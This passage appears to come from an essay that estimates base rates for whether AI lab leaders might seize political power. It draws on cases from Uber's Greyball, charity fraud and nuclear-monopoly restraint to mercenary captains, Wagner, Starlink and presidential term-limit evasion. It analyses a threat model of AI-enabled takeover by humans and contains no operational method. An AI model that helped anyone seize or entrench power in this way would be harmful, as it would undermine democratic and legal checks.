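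All of this was open political campaigning, though self-interested, and the mayor could refuse. But in March 2017, a year after Barry and Pollman circulated their draft, the New York Times reported that Uber had used a tool called Greyball to evade inspectors in cities where the authorities had banned or resisted its service. Staff picked out users they believed to be inspectors, and the app showed those users cars that did not exist, so they could not order a ride and catch the driver. Uber replied that the tool denied rides to people who broke its terms of service, including opponents who colluded with officials on stings and people who meant to harm drivers. Within days, the company said it would forbid employees to use Greyball against regulators.

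Uber's Greyball software is more relevant than any fraud statistic to the second half of the definition of seizing political power, which is escaping the checks that law sets. Uber built the software to make a law unenforceable against itself, and for a time it apparently worked. However, this falls far short of being able to ignore all courts, because the officials Uber evaded were enforcing local taxi rules, and every other authority could still act against the company. Federal prosecutors opened an investigation after the report on Greyball. Uber's investors pressed its founder, Travis Kalanick, to resign in June 2017 after a run of scandals.

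Other cases support the same distinction. The music-sharing company Napster declared bankruptcy after it gave up on complying with a court injunction. In Ohio, a group spent more than $20 million on a failed ballot initiative that would have legalised marijuana and given the initiative's backers the exclusive right to grow it for recreational use. In *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, Collier, Dubal and Carter examined the politics of regulating Uber in American cities, state legislatures and courts, and found that these politics did not match existing models of regulation. Uber often got what it wanted, but it depended on decisions by people who could have refused.

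Legal scholars disagree about whether this conduct is harmful on balance. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) argues that lawbreaking of this kind can open neglected routes for democratic feedback and change. Taxi rules that protected the owners of scarce licences, for example, may have deserved a challenge. A forecaster who counts every regulatory entrepreneur as a would-be usurper would therefore include some people who did little wrong beyond competing with a protected industry.

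The strategy of growing too big to ban could still become more dangerous in AI. A city can manage without Uber, but a government that came to depend on a company's systems for its own work, as Forethought fears, might find the company very hard to punish. Founders are also the best match for most lab leaders in selection, since they chose to start a company and then succeeded. Their constraints vary widely. Kalanick left under pressure from investors, but nobody can outvote Zuckerberg. Their opportunity was limited, since these companies could hope to escape at most a particular body of regulation.

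### Heads of nonprofits

There is plenty of information about theft from charities, but no good measured rate. Since 2008 the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has required charities to disclose any significant "diversion" of assets, meaning theft or other unauthorised use. A diversion is significant if it exceeds $250,000, or 5% of the charity's annual receipts or total assets. Harris, Petrovits and Yetman (2015), in *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Organizations*, studied 764 such disclosures by 682 charities from 2008 to 2012.

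Harris and colleagues matched each charity that disclosed a theft with one of similar size, in the same field and year, that had reported nothing. This design is good for finding out what distinguishes charities that suffer theft, but it cannot give a rate for charities in general, because half the sample was chosen for having disclosed a theft. As a rough estimate, if we assume for illustration that 200,000 charities filed the full tax form each year, the disclosures in the sample would amount to about one charity in a thousand per year. The true figure would be higher, because charities do not notice every theft or report every one they notice. Harris and colleagues cite a study of frauds covered in the news in which 10% of the charities had failed to make the required report.

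Even a perfectly measured rate of diversion would include many organisations whose heads were victims of the theft. Half the disclosures identified someone inside the charity as the culprit, 12% identified an outsider, and 38% named nobody. The insiders included ordinary employees. Among the large losses that Harris and colleagues mention are employee theft at the Memorial Sloan-Kettering cancer centre and a $26 million write-off at New York University caused by a fraudulent investment manager. Nonprofit Quarterly, commenting on the database the study drew its cases from, called for distinguishing nonprofits that abuse the public's trust from those whose employees abuse the nonprofit's trust. Only the first kind could tell us much about the character of the people in charge, and the data do not separate the two.

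The comparison with matched charities is more informative about constraints. Charities with an independent audit were about 35% less likely to have a diversion, as were those that managed themselves instead of contracting management out. Government grants and publicly traded debt, which both bring outside monitors, were each associated with a 38% lower likelihood. Harris and colleagues are careful to call these associations. A badly run charity may both neglect audits and attract thieves, in which case ordering an audit would reduce the likelihood of diversion by less than 35%. A well-monitored charity is also more likely to discover and disclose a theft, which biases the results in the other direction.

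Charities generally seem less prepared for fraud than listed companies. According to Fortune (2026), 52% of nonprofit staff report receiving any training on fraud risks, compared with 83% of employees at publicly traded companies. Harris and colleagues describe volunteer boards that may lack financial expertise and a culture that relies on trust. They also warn that founders and executive directors with excessive control may be able to bypass safeguards.

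Among lab leaders, Altman and Amodei best fit the class of nonprofit heads, but the fit is weak because most nonprofit heads do not also run a business that investors value in the hundreds of billions of dollars. People may also enter nonprofit work for very different reasons than they would build a frontier AI company. Lab leaders resemble nonprofit heads mainly in claiming to work for the public good.

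### Whether professed altruism lowers misconduct

If people who publicly commit to doing good were much less likely to break the law, the stated missions of OpenAI and Anthropic would be a reason to lower the estimate for their leaders. West tried to check this with the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth, which Musk and Zuckerberg have signed. West and a colleague, Gina Stuessy, searched for lawsuits and crimes connected with the signatories. They worked through the list alphabetically and stopped after 115 of the 232 entries because the search took too long, so they probably did not reach Musk or Zuckerberg.

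They found that 25% of the signatories they checked had faced accusations of financial misconduct and that 10% had, in West's word, been "convicted" of it. About 4% had spent at least a day in prison. In all, 41% had faced at least one substantial allegation of financial, sexual or other misconduct. West concluded that altruism is not a reason to expect a substantially lower risk, and that signatories were, if anything, more likely to commit financial crimes than Y Combinator's founders.

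Readers objected strongly to the word "convicted" because West had included people who lost civil cases, such as suits brought by the securities regulator, and had explained this only in a footnote. A lawyer among the critics called the claim false. Civil cases require less proof than criminal ones and need not involve a crime, and a rich defendant may settle an accusation because fighting it would cost more. The same critic estimated that about a third of American adults have faced criminal charges, and argued that the rates looked unremarkable, or even low, by comparison. West replied that he had asked lawyers for a word that covered both criminal and civil findings and had not found one, but he agreed that the explanation would have been better in the main text.

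The 10% figure is still usable after that exchange, as long as readers don't take it for a criminal conviction rate. The exchange also shows that legal outcomes are a poor measure of wrongdoing. West found little relation between the punishments in his data and how badly he thought people had behaved. One of the longest prison sentences went to a Norwegian businessman over an illegal yacht licence, while many people accused of serious financial offences settled without admitting anything.

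The comparison with Y Combinator drew other objections. Signatories are older, richer and more famous than start-up founders, so they have had more time to get into trouble and are more attractive targets for lawsuits. Many run listed companies, whose accounts are open to inspection. West had also searched for everything the signatories had ever done, but only for fraud connected with the start-ups. He accepted most of this, and had listed age, wealth and stock-market listing as possible explanations from the start. A reader suggested comparing signatories with the world's hundred richest people. West agreed that billionaires who had not signed would be a better comparison, but said that he had mainly wanted a base rate and was unlikely to pursue it further.

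The mismatch is easier to see with the counts side by side.

| Group | What counts as a case | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large listed US companies | Alleged securities fraud under way, including an estimate of hidden cases | One year | 10% |
| Y Combinator companies worth over $100 million | Serious public allegation of fraud | Life of the company so far | 1–2% |
| Giving Pledge signatories | Accusation of financial misconduct | Life of the person so far | 25% |
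| Giving Pledge signatories | Criminal conviction or civil judgment over financial misconduct | Life of the person so far | 10% |

Another reader proposed adjusting roughly for age by dividing each rate by the number of years it covers. If the signatories had been rich for 20 years on average and the start-ups were ten years old, the accusation rate would be about 1.25% a year among signatories and 0.1% to 0.2% among the start-ups. With these made-up time spans, age would account for half the gap, and the wider search and the greater visibility of billionaires might account for the rest.

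Signing the pledge may not be strong evidence of altruism, because the pledge is not legally binding and, as critics pointed out, signing it is an easy way to repair a reputation. West had the impression that many signatories are generous by ordinary standards, including some whose alleged offences he considered the worst. But he told his critics that he wanted to stay agnostic about whether signatories behave worse than other groups, apart from the comparison with Y Combinator.

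His data therefore do not show that professed altruists offend more than other billionaires, but they make it hard to believe that altruists hardly ever offend. The likelihood ratio of a public promise to benefit humanity is unknown, and this count does not justify putting it far from 1. Neither Altman nor Amodei should receive a much lower estimate, or a higher one, merely because his company has a mission.

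### Mission as restraint or justification

A mission could make a leader's conduct better or worse. The criminologist Donald Cressey argued in the early 1950s that people commit fraud when they have a pressing financial problem, an opportunity to cheat with little risk of getting caught, and a way to square the act with their picture of themselves, which researchers call *rationalisation*. Someone who believes in a charity's work may find it harder to justify stealing from it, but may find it easier to justify breaking the law for its sake if they think the work is all-important.

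Harris and colleagues found some evidence that a charity's mission restrains theft. They reasoned that potential thieves would find it harder to justify stealing from a charity that spends more of its budget on its mission and less on administration. Charities with a diversion of assets had spent an average of 75.6% of their budgets on the mission, compared with 78.5% in the matched group, and the association held when the researchers controlled for governance. The test is indirect, though, because high administrative costs may simply reflect poor management, which would also make theft easier.

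Bankman-Fried is the obvious contrary example. He said for years that he was making money to give it away, and he did give large sums. A jury convicted him in 2023 of defrauding FTX's customers, investors and lenders. He denied intending to defraud anyone, so whether he used his cause to justify his conduct remains a matter of interpretation. The Giving Pledge had already removed him, so he does not appear in West's count.

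A comment on that count proposed separating the two effects by comparing signatories with equally rich people who had not signed. If signatories offended more, they might be accepting crimes that they could justify by the good they meant to do, whereas equal rates would make wealth or weak enforcement the more likely cause. Nobody has made this comparison. West mentioned a third possibility, from a book on white-collar crime, that conscience has little influence on such crimes. On this account, people's moral instincts react to a beggar in the street but not to an aggressive accounting entry, so a kinder person may give more to the beggar and still cheat just as readily on the accounts.

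A charity head who embezzles takes money from the cause, so devotion to the cause is a reason not to do it. A lab leader who seized power could claim to be serving the cause, for instance by keeping dangerous AI out of worse hands. The same conviction might therefore discourage embezzlement, the offence recorded in the charity data, and encourage a seizure of power, the offence being forecast. Even a very low rate of theft among sincere nonprofit heads would be weak evidence that sincerity protects against a seizure of power.

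A mission restrains a leader more dependably when someone else can enforce it. The audits, lenders and grant-makers in the study by Harris and colleagues provide restraint that does not depend on anyone's conscience. OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust have the formal power to restrain leaders in a similar way, but that may not be enough. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days.

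### The missing opportunities

These studies document chief executives, founders and nonprofit heads misleading investors, evading regulations and losing or stealing money. People commit such offences to get richer or grow their organisations faster within the existing order, and they usually depend on that order, because a fraudulently inflated share has value only while courts protect property. Somebody who tried to take over a state would be risking the company, its shareholders' money and their own liberty for a different kind of reward. A person might be capable of one and not the other, and the rates above don't measure how often the same person is capable of both.

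The absence of coups by company and nonprofit heads is almost no evidence that they would refuse to seize power, because hardly any of them ever had a chance to take control of a state. Suppose that one company head in 100,000 ever gets such a chance, and that we look back over the careers of 10,000 of them. If none would take the chance, we are certain to find no attempts. If a fifth would take it, which would make them an extremely dangerous group, the probability of finding no attempts is still about 98%.

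## Holders of unprecedented military technology

Unlike most company heads, people who control a decisive weapon or a private army sometimes get a chance to seize a state. If advanced AI could do the work of soldiers, lab leaders might come to resemble people in this class. It includes governments with a weapon that nobody else has, the scientists and firms that built it, and private owners of armed force. These holders behaved so differently that an average across all of them would mean little.

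### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It used none in war after Nagasaki and did not attack any country to preserve its monopoly. People who hope that lab leaders would show restraint with a decisive technology can cite those four years, but whether the comparison holds depends on why the United States held back.

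The US nuclear monopoly was weaker than most people could have known. The country had 2 weapons in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, according to the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) adds that the armed forces lacked teams to assemble the few bombs they had, and that planners then thought defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400. President Harry Truman learned the state of the stockpile only in 1947, and looked "grim and gray" at the news. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the 1946 law that put nuclear weapons under civilian control, complained about the secrecy in a 1949 speech. He said that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew whether the country had five bombs or five hundred, according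 to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010).

In 1946 the United States offered, under the Baruch Plan, to destroy its bombs and give up its nuclear monopoly if every country submitted its nuclear industry to United Nations control. Quester (2008), in *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study for the Pentagon, suggests that Stalin refused because he may have feared the presence of international managers on Soviet soil, and because he wanted a bomb of his own, which his scientists had been working on since 1943. The plan also favored the United States. If the agreement had later broken down, only the Americans would have had experience of building a bomb, and they would probably have won the race to rearm.

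Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill, who was then out of office, wanted to use force or the threat of it to keep the nuclear monopoly. *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, Blackwell's review of Quester's earlier book *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), stresses that Russell advocated threatening war, though he would have been prepared to carry out the threat. He wanted to make a later war between two nuclear powers impossible. Quester also names Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project to build the bomb, and the air force general Curtis LeMay among the advocates.

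The idea of preventive war also reached the president through official channels. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a December 1947 report on the atomic tests at Bikini, in which the evaluation board wanted the country to revise its traditional notion of aggression so that it could strike before an enemy did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, sent the report to the White House and marked these paragraphs for Truman's attention. They acknowledged that the decision was political and Truman's to make, but did not argue against the change. Truman rejected preventive war and wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing except peace. In 1950 the air force removed General Orvil Anderson as head of the Air War College after he recommended a preventive attack in an interview.

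Historians disagree about how much support preventive war had. Gentile quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who remembered it as a live issue for a very small but earnest minority. Marc Trachtenberg's essay *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) found such thinking much more widespread among officials and traced it up to 1954. An H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on his work notes his view that the impulse was stronger than many scholars have held. A wasting asset is a military lead that loses its value as a rival catches up, which gives its owner a reason to use it early. A company that expected to lose a large lead in AI would have the same reason.

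Sceptics reply that the American atomic monopoly was too weak and too short to have tempted anyone. The Harmon Report, a 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs, estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry but would not break the population's will, and might even strengthen it. The historian David Holloway notes that the emergency war plan then included the assumption that such an attack would not defeat the Soviet Union. On this account, Truman's decision not to go to war showed prudence more than restraint, because he probably would not have won quickly.

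Quester answers that the weakness was partly a choice. A government determined to exploit its monopoly would have built bombs faster, as the Americans did after the 1948 crisis over Berlin. Japan had surrendered after two bombs, and Stalin privately feared the American arsenal. Many officials also expected the monopoly to last about ten years, so the Soviet test surprised them. The comparison with Japan is weak, because Japan had already lost most of its navy and many of its cities. The ten-year expectation also counts against Quester's argument, since a leader who thinks he has plenty of time feels less pressure to act.

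Later events are a better test of the sceptics' argument. By 1953 the United States had 1,169 weapons and the Soviet Union had far fewer, with little ability to deliver them to American cities. The officials Trachtenberg describes were still discussing preventive war, yet neither Truman nor his successor Dwight Eisenhower began one, and Eisenhower's government formally ruled it out in 1954. A shortage of bombs can't explain these decisions. Fear of retaliation may partly explain them, since the Soviet Union could by then have struck American allies in Europe. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that no president who faced a real prospect of nuclear war believed that dominance was achievable or safe.

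Quester gives most weight to a moral aversion to starting wars and argues that a liberal democracy could not have begun a war of mass destruction in cold blood. If he is right, the restraint came largely from the political system. Truman answered to voters and Congress, and a civilian commission held the bombs. In 1948 he refused his defence secretary's request to hand them over to the military. Some of the officers who planned for the bomb's use wanted more freedom to strike first, but an elected president refused. The leader of an AI lab does not answer to voters, and at a company like Meta the founder has the final say.

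Whether the United States showed restraint also depends on how restraint is defined. Gallucci (2002), in *A Question of Strategic Nuclear Weapons Policy*, faults Quester for lumping together intimidation, assertive diplomacy and an actual nuclear attack, although some of these are much more thinkable than others. The United States attacked nobody, but it used its position to apply pressure. During the Berlin blockade, Truman sent B-29s, the type of bomber that had destroyed Hiroshima, to Britain, although these aircraft could not carry atomic weapons.

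A full explanation of why Truman started no war would not explain why he did not take over his own state, which is a different act from attacking a foreign rival. In November 1948, Truman controlled the world's only nuclear arsenal and faced an election that most observers expected him to lose. The arsenal could not keep him in office, because an atomic bomb cannot arrest legislators or run a ministry. AI that could replace soldiers and officials might do both, so Truman never faced the temptation that matters most for lab leaders.

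### The scientists who built the bomb

The scientists of the Manhattan Project understood the bomb better than anyone in government, but this gave them almost no control over its use. Some of them had asked the government to get involved. According to a Department of Energy history, Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt, with Leo Szilard's help, to urge support for nuclear research, and Szilard was among the most vocal advocates of a bomb programme. The army took charge in 1942. It paid for the laboratories, owned the plants and the uranium, and took possession of the finished bombs.

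By mid-1945 some scientists had second thoughts about using the bomb. A committee at the Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, recommended first demonstrating it in an uninhabited place. In July Szilard collected about seventy signatures for a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen and refused detailed surrender terms. The petition went through army channels and did not reach Truman before Hiroshima. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, and three other senior scientists had already advised the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

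After the war, scientists had some influence through ordinary politics, and helped persuade Congress to put atomic energy under civilian control. They had less influence when they opposed the government's plans. Truman overruled Oppenheimer and other advisers who argued against developing the hydrogen bomb, and in 1954 the government revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance. The companies that worked on the Manhattan Project had no more say than the scientists. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and left in 1946.

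The army could not take away what the scientists knew. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed bomb designs to Soviet intelligence and probably helped end the American monopoly sooner. He affected the balance of power far more than Szilard's petition did, but he helped another state and gained no power for himself.

Lab leaders might lose control in the same way once a government decides that their systems are essential to national security. The government could pass a law placing the models under public control, or use its influence as a major customer. But a frontier company starts from a stronger position than the scientists did, because it owns its models, raises money from private investors and employs the people who keep the systems running. The scientists had lost most of their bargaining power by the time the bomb worked, because the army had paid for everything. If a government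 first takes an interest after a company has built the decisive system, it would have to buy, regulate or seize that system, and might need the company's cooperation to operate it.

Building a weapon doesn't seem to produce any one attitude towards using it, either. Blackwell lists both Szilard and the mathematician John von Neumann among the advocates of preventive war whom Quester discusses, people who favoured threatening or attacking the Soviet Union. Yet Szilard had also tried to stop the bombing of Japan. Amodei has likened himself to Szilard, but even if the likeness is accurate, it is hard to say what it predicts.

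### Mercenary captains and company armies

Private owners of armed force come closer to the outcome in question. In fifteenth-century Italy, rich cities without large armies of their own hired *condottieri*, captains who brought their own troops. When the last Visconti duke of Milan died in 1447 without a male heir, the citizens declared a republic and hired Francesco Sforza, the duke's son-in-law, to fight Venice. Sforza defeated the Venetians at Caravaggio in September 1448. The next month he made a treaty with them, turned his army against Milan and cut off its food. In February 1450 the starving city let him in, and he became duke. His family ruled for most of the next half-century.

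Niccolò Machiavelli used Sforza as a warning in *The Prince*, which he wrote around 1513. He argued that an incompetent captain ruins his employer by losing, while a capable one seeks his own greatness by turning on his employer or attacking others against the employer's wishes. Machiavelli acknowledged that John Hawkwood, an Englishman who served Florence in the fourteenth century, never turned on the city. But he argued that because Hawkwood had not won a great victory, nobody could know what he would have done with Florence at his mercy.

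Machiavelli had a stake in the question, since he had spent years organising a citizen militia to replace mercenaries. The historian Michael Mallett, in *Mercenaries and Their Masters* (1974), described a more orderly system in which states increasingly kept captains on long contracts and rewarded good service. Bartolomeo Colleoni changed sides early in his career, but then commanded Venice's land forces for twenty years until his death in 1475 and left the republic much of his fortune. Venice also punished captains it distrusted, and beheaded the Count of Carmagnola in 1432 after a suspiciously slow campaign against its enemies. An employer with steady revenue and a credible threat of punishment could apparently keep a capable captain, but the new and divided Milanese republic could not.

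The East India Company, an English trading company with a royal charter and its own troops, came to dominate Bengal but remained subject to the British state. In 1757 its commander Robert Clive conspired with the ruler of Bengal's bankers and one of his generals, defeated the ruler at Plassey and put the general on the throne. By 1765 the company had the right to collect the province's taxes, and in the early nineteenth century its army numbered around 200,000 men. It never tried to overthrow the British government. It spent heavily to influence Parliament, but Parliament began regulating it in 1773 and transferred its Indian territories to the Crown in 1858, after a major rebellion. This suggests that a forecast about lab leaders should specify which state is at risk, because a company that could never take over the United States might still be able to dominate a much weaker country.

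The Wagner Group's mutiny in June 2023 is the most recent case of a private army turning on its own state. Wagner, a Russian force owned by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, had done much of the fighting for the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut. The defence ministry then told irregular units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Prigozhin's independence. His men occupied a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column to within about 200 kilometres of Moscow. President Vladimir Putin called this treason, while Prigozhin denied attempting a coup and described it as a "march for justice" against the military leadership. He turned back within a day under a deal that the president of Belarus brokered, and died in a plane crash two months later. The Kremlin denied any part in his death.

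Few regular units fought Wagner's column, but hardly any joined it, and Putin said afterwards that the state had fully financed the group. Prigozhin therefore had a private army but no independent means to support it. Accounts of his aims differ on whether he tried to seize political power. At a minimum, he used force to escape the state's control over his organisation. His motive seems to have been partly defensive. This matters for lab leaders because even one with no wish to rule might resist a government that was about to take over their lab.

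### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's SpaceX, has been vital to Ukrainian forces since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. That autumn Ukraine wanted to use it to steer explosive boats towards the Russian fleet in Crimea. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near the coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused a request to activate it because SpaceX would have been complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction. In 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered coverage cut during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

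A more serious dispute began overnight on 13–14 October 2026, when Ukrainian drone units found that terminals on Starshield, the military version of Starlink, lost their connection when moving above a certain speed. The units had to cancel some missions. America 2.0's *Starlink in Ukraine* (2026), a tracker that grades the competing claims, notes that Starshield runs on a Pentagon contract. President Volodymyr Zelensky blamed both SpaceX and the United States, and said he did not know whether anyone had pushed Musk. Musk said that the American military decides such limits and that ultimately "POTUS makes the call", according to The News International's *Elon Musk addresses SpaceX’s move to restrict Starlink in Ukraine* (2026).

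Reuters then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the order had come from the White House, though one senior official told the agency that it had not come from the president, according to Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink’s operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026). YAC News' *Musk ordered Starlink speed cap that sabotaged Ukrainian air defence drones* (2026) cites officials who blame Musk, and adds that Trump and the Pentagon deny ordering the restriction. YAC News is a small outlet and weak support for such a charge, which contradicts the accounts of both Musk and Reuters' sources. Later in the month, according to Scripps News' *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms* (2026), Musk accused Ukraine's military of breaking Starlink's terms of service by using the civilian network for drone strikes, which Ukrainian officials disputed.

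If the White House gave the order, the US government was exercising power through a private company. If SpaceX acted alone, its management limited what an army at war could do, possibly in breach of a contract. Neither version meets the definition of seizing political power, because Ukraine's government kept control of its territory and forces. But the public still does not know who made the decision, which disrupted military operations. If a company supplied AI for much of a state's work, similar confusion about who had ordered what could delay the response to a real seizure of power.

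Another difference between Musk and Sforza is that Sforza commanded the soldiers and could order them to march on the capital. Musk owned a communications network, so he could withhold something an army needed but could not order it to march. Today's AI companies have at most Musk's kind of power.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about which military uses of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, their contract would allow. Anthropic insisted on prohibiting mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic* says the Pentagon wanted both uses. The Pentagon's spokesman said in February that it wanted neither, but that it must be free to use the model for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. Emil Michael, a senior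 Pentagon official, accused Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, of wanting to control the military personally. Amodei had written that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not private companies, and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations.

The government ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and on 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled in its favour. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation unlawful retaliation. Her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. But the government could not tell other agencies to cut ties, or forbid military contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic, as the newsletter Popular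 AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

In September, in a separate case, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's supply-chain risk label on Anthropic. The court found "ample support" for the label, with one judge dissenting, and Anthropic was considering its next step (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* notes that the decision relied on a broad reading of a procurement-security law, and suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon.

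Anthropic's supporters say it was refusing to help a government act in ways that could threaten citizens' freedom. If they are right, Amodei's stance made it slightly harder for someone else to abuse power. The Pentagon's side objects that an unelected private supplier should not decide what the armed forces may do within the law. Both views can be reasonable, because a company's right to refuse is a useful check while governments have other suppliers but becomes a kind of political power if they have none.

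Refusing a customer's terms is lawful, so the dispute is not an example of seizing power. Like Prigozhin, Amodei faced a state that threatened his organisation's position, but he responded with a lawsuit. The dispute shows that in 2026 the state could seriously harm a frontier company, and that a court could limit the harm. It doesn't show how Amodei would behave with an army of AI systems, because he had no such army and had a good chance of winning in court.

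### How well these cases fit

The four tests give a different result for each kind of holder.

| Holder | Opportunity | Selection | Constraints | Outcome recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US president, 1945–1949 | The bomb could not help him rule unlawfully | Elected politician | Voters, Congress, civilian custody | Preventive war abroad |
| Manhattan Project scientists | None | Built the technology, as lab leaders do | The army owned the weapons | Influence over use |
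| Mercenary captains | Real for some | Rose through war and family ties | Pay, rival captains, punishment | Seizure of a state |
| East India Company | Real in Bengal, not in Britain | Commercial company, as labs are | Weak abroad, growing at home | Seizure of a state |
| Wagner | Doubtful | Businessman with state patronage | State funding, regular army | Mutiny with disputed aims |
| SpaceX and Anthropic | None so far | Lab leaders themselves | Those that lab leaders face today | Disputes over access and use |

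The people most like lab leaders in how they were selected and what constrains them have not yet had a real opportunity to seize power. Those who had one faced weaker courts and rose by different routes. Italian mercenary captains are probably the best guide to how people behave when a state depends on armed force that answers to a private person. But many of them came from ruling families or had spent their lives in war, and fifteenth-century Italians often accepted a successful captain as a legitimate prince. For both reasons, the captains were probably more willing to seize power than a modern company head would be.

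A single clean case, such as the American monopoly, is compatible with almost any rate of seizure. The method used earlier for classes with no recorded seizures gives an upper limit of 95%. The private holders described above are Sforza, Hawkwood, Carmagnola, Colleoni, the East India Company, Prigozhin, Musk and Amodei. If only Sforza counts as having seized power, Laplace's rule gives 20%. Counting the East India Company's takeover of Bengal and Prigozhin's mutiny as well raises this to 40%. If we also restrict the class to those three, on the grounds that only they had a real chance, it rises to 80%.

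None of these percentages is a usable base rate, because the cases were chosen for being famous or recent. If the list also included fifty little-remembered captains who served out their contracts, Sforza's single seizure would give a rate of 3.3%. Even a complete list would mix holders who had little in common apart from access to force. Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, observes that good historians embrace context and what cannot be generalised, which frustrates people who want lessons for policy. Political scientists have compiled much larger records of coups by regular officers and of rulers who overstayed their terms, and those records can support actual base rates.

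## People who took or kept political power unlawfully

Hundreds of people have staged coups or refused to leave office, which is the behavior the forecast is about. But the class includes only people who tried to take or keep power unlawfully, so its base rate is 100% and can't be used to estimate how likely a lab leader is to try. The slightly wider class of "aspiring autocrats" also includes people who wanted to rule unlawfully and never acted. Placing a lab leader in that class assumes that the leader has this ambition, which is in question.

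This fault, *selection on the outcome*, also spoils comparisons of personality. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 presidents tried to stay in office unlawfully, and that 30 of those 40 believed that they alone could save the country. A biographer who studied only those 40 might mistake the belief for a warning sign, without learning how common it was among the other 960. If 60% of the others believed the same, then 576 presidents held the belief and left on time. A president who held it would have a 30 in 606 chance of trying to stay, or about 5%, compared with 4% for presidents in general.

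The reference class should also include everyone who had the same opportunity to take or keep power unlawfully but didn't use it. These people are usually hard to trace, but presidents who face term limits are an exception. The constitution fixes when a president must leave office, so researchers can list all these dates and check what each president did as the date approached.

### Presidents who reached their term limits

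*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) lists occasions on which a president's last permitted term ran out. It covers the countries whose constitutions had a presidential term limit at any point after 2000, except some very small states and a few unusual cases. The list has 234 such occasions in 106 countries, up to August 2018.

There was a serious attempt to get around the limit on 60 of these occasions (26%), although the essay's abstract gives the share as one third or more. In six of the 60 cases, the person who stood to benefit was a former or future president rather than the incumbent. Without those six, the share is 23%.

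Versteeg and colleagues counted a president's failed effort to stay in office as an attempt if it involved formal steps, such as a bill or a court case. They did not count jokes or passing remarks. For less formal proposals, they looked at whether the president had taken concrete steps and whether there had been protests or intimidation. Frederick Chiluba of Zambia counts because he pushed for an amendment and bullied his opponents, even though he gave up the day before the bill was due in parliament. The same president can appear more than once. Álvaro Uribe of Colombia won an extension in 2006 and failed to get another in 2010.

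| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Adopting a new constitution and restarting the count of terms | 5 | 5 |
| Getting courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Installing a successor whom the president could control | 6 | 2 |
| Delaying elections | 3 | 3 |

Two thirds of the attempts succeeded. When an amendment failed, it was usually because of popular resistance, and protesters in Burkina Faso and Paraguay set fire to the parliament. Colombia's Constitutional Court, which stopped Uribe in 2010, was the only national court to halt an attempt. Courts helped the president in 30% of the successful cases.

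The average rate of 26% describes neither the world's strongest democracies nor other countries well. Outside the strongest democracies, about half of the presidents who reached their term limit tried to stay in office. If nearly all 60 attempts took place in those countries, then roughly 120 of the 234 terms ended there, and the remaining 110 or so ended in strong democracies with hardly any attempts.

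Most of these attempts also fall outside the definition of seizing political power or are borderline cases. None of the 60 presidents or their allies openly defied the constitution. In Rwanda, 3.6 million people signed petitions to let Paul Kagame run again, parliament passed an amendment with the required majority, and 98.9% of voters approved it in a referendum. Kagame changed the law before he stayed, whether or not the vote was fair. If only open defiance of the constitution counts, there were no seizures in 234 cases. Laplace's rule then gives a probability of 0.4%, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.3%.

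A count of zero is too strict, though, because the definition includes escaping legal checks. A president who fills the highest court with loyalists and then has it remove the term limit has arguably done that. The right count is somewhere between zero and 60, but finding it would require judging each case separately, and reasonable people would disagree about many of them.

Presidents who reach a term limit are also probably more popular and more skilled than presidents who lost office earlier, since they have won at least one election and completed a full term. That makes them a better guide to people who are good at holding power than to people who happen to come near it.

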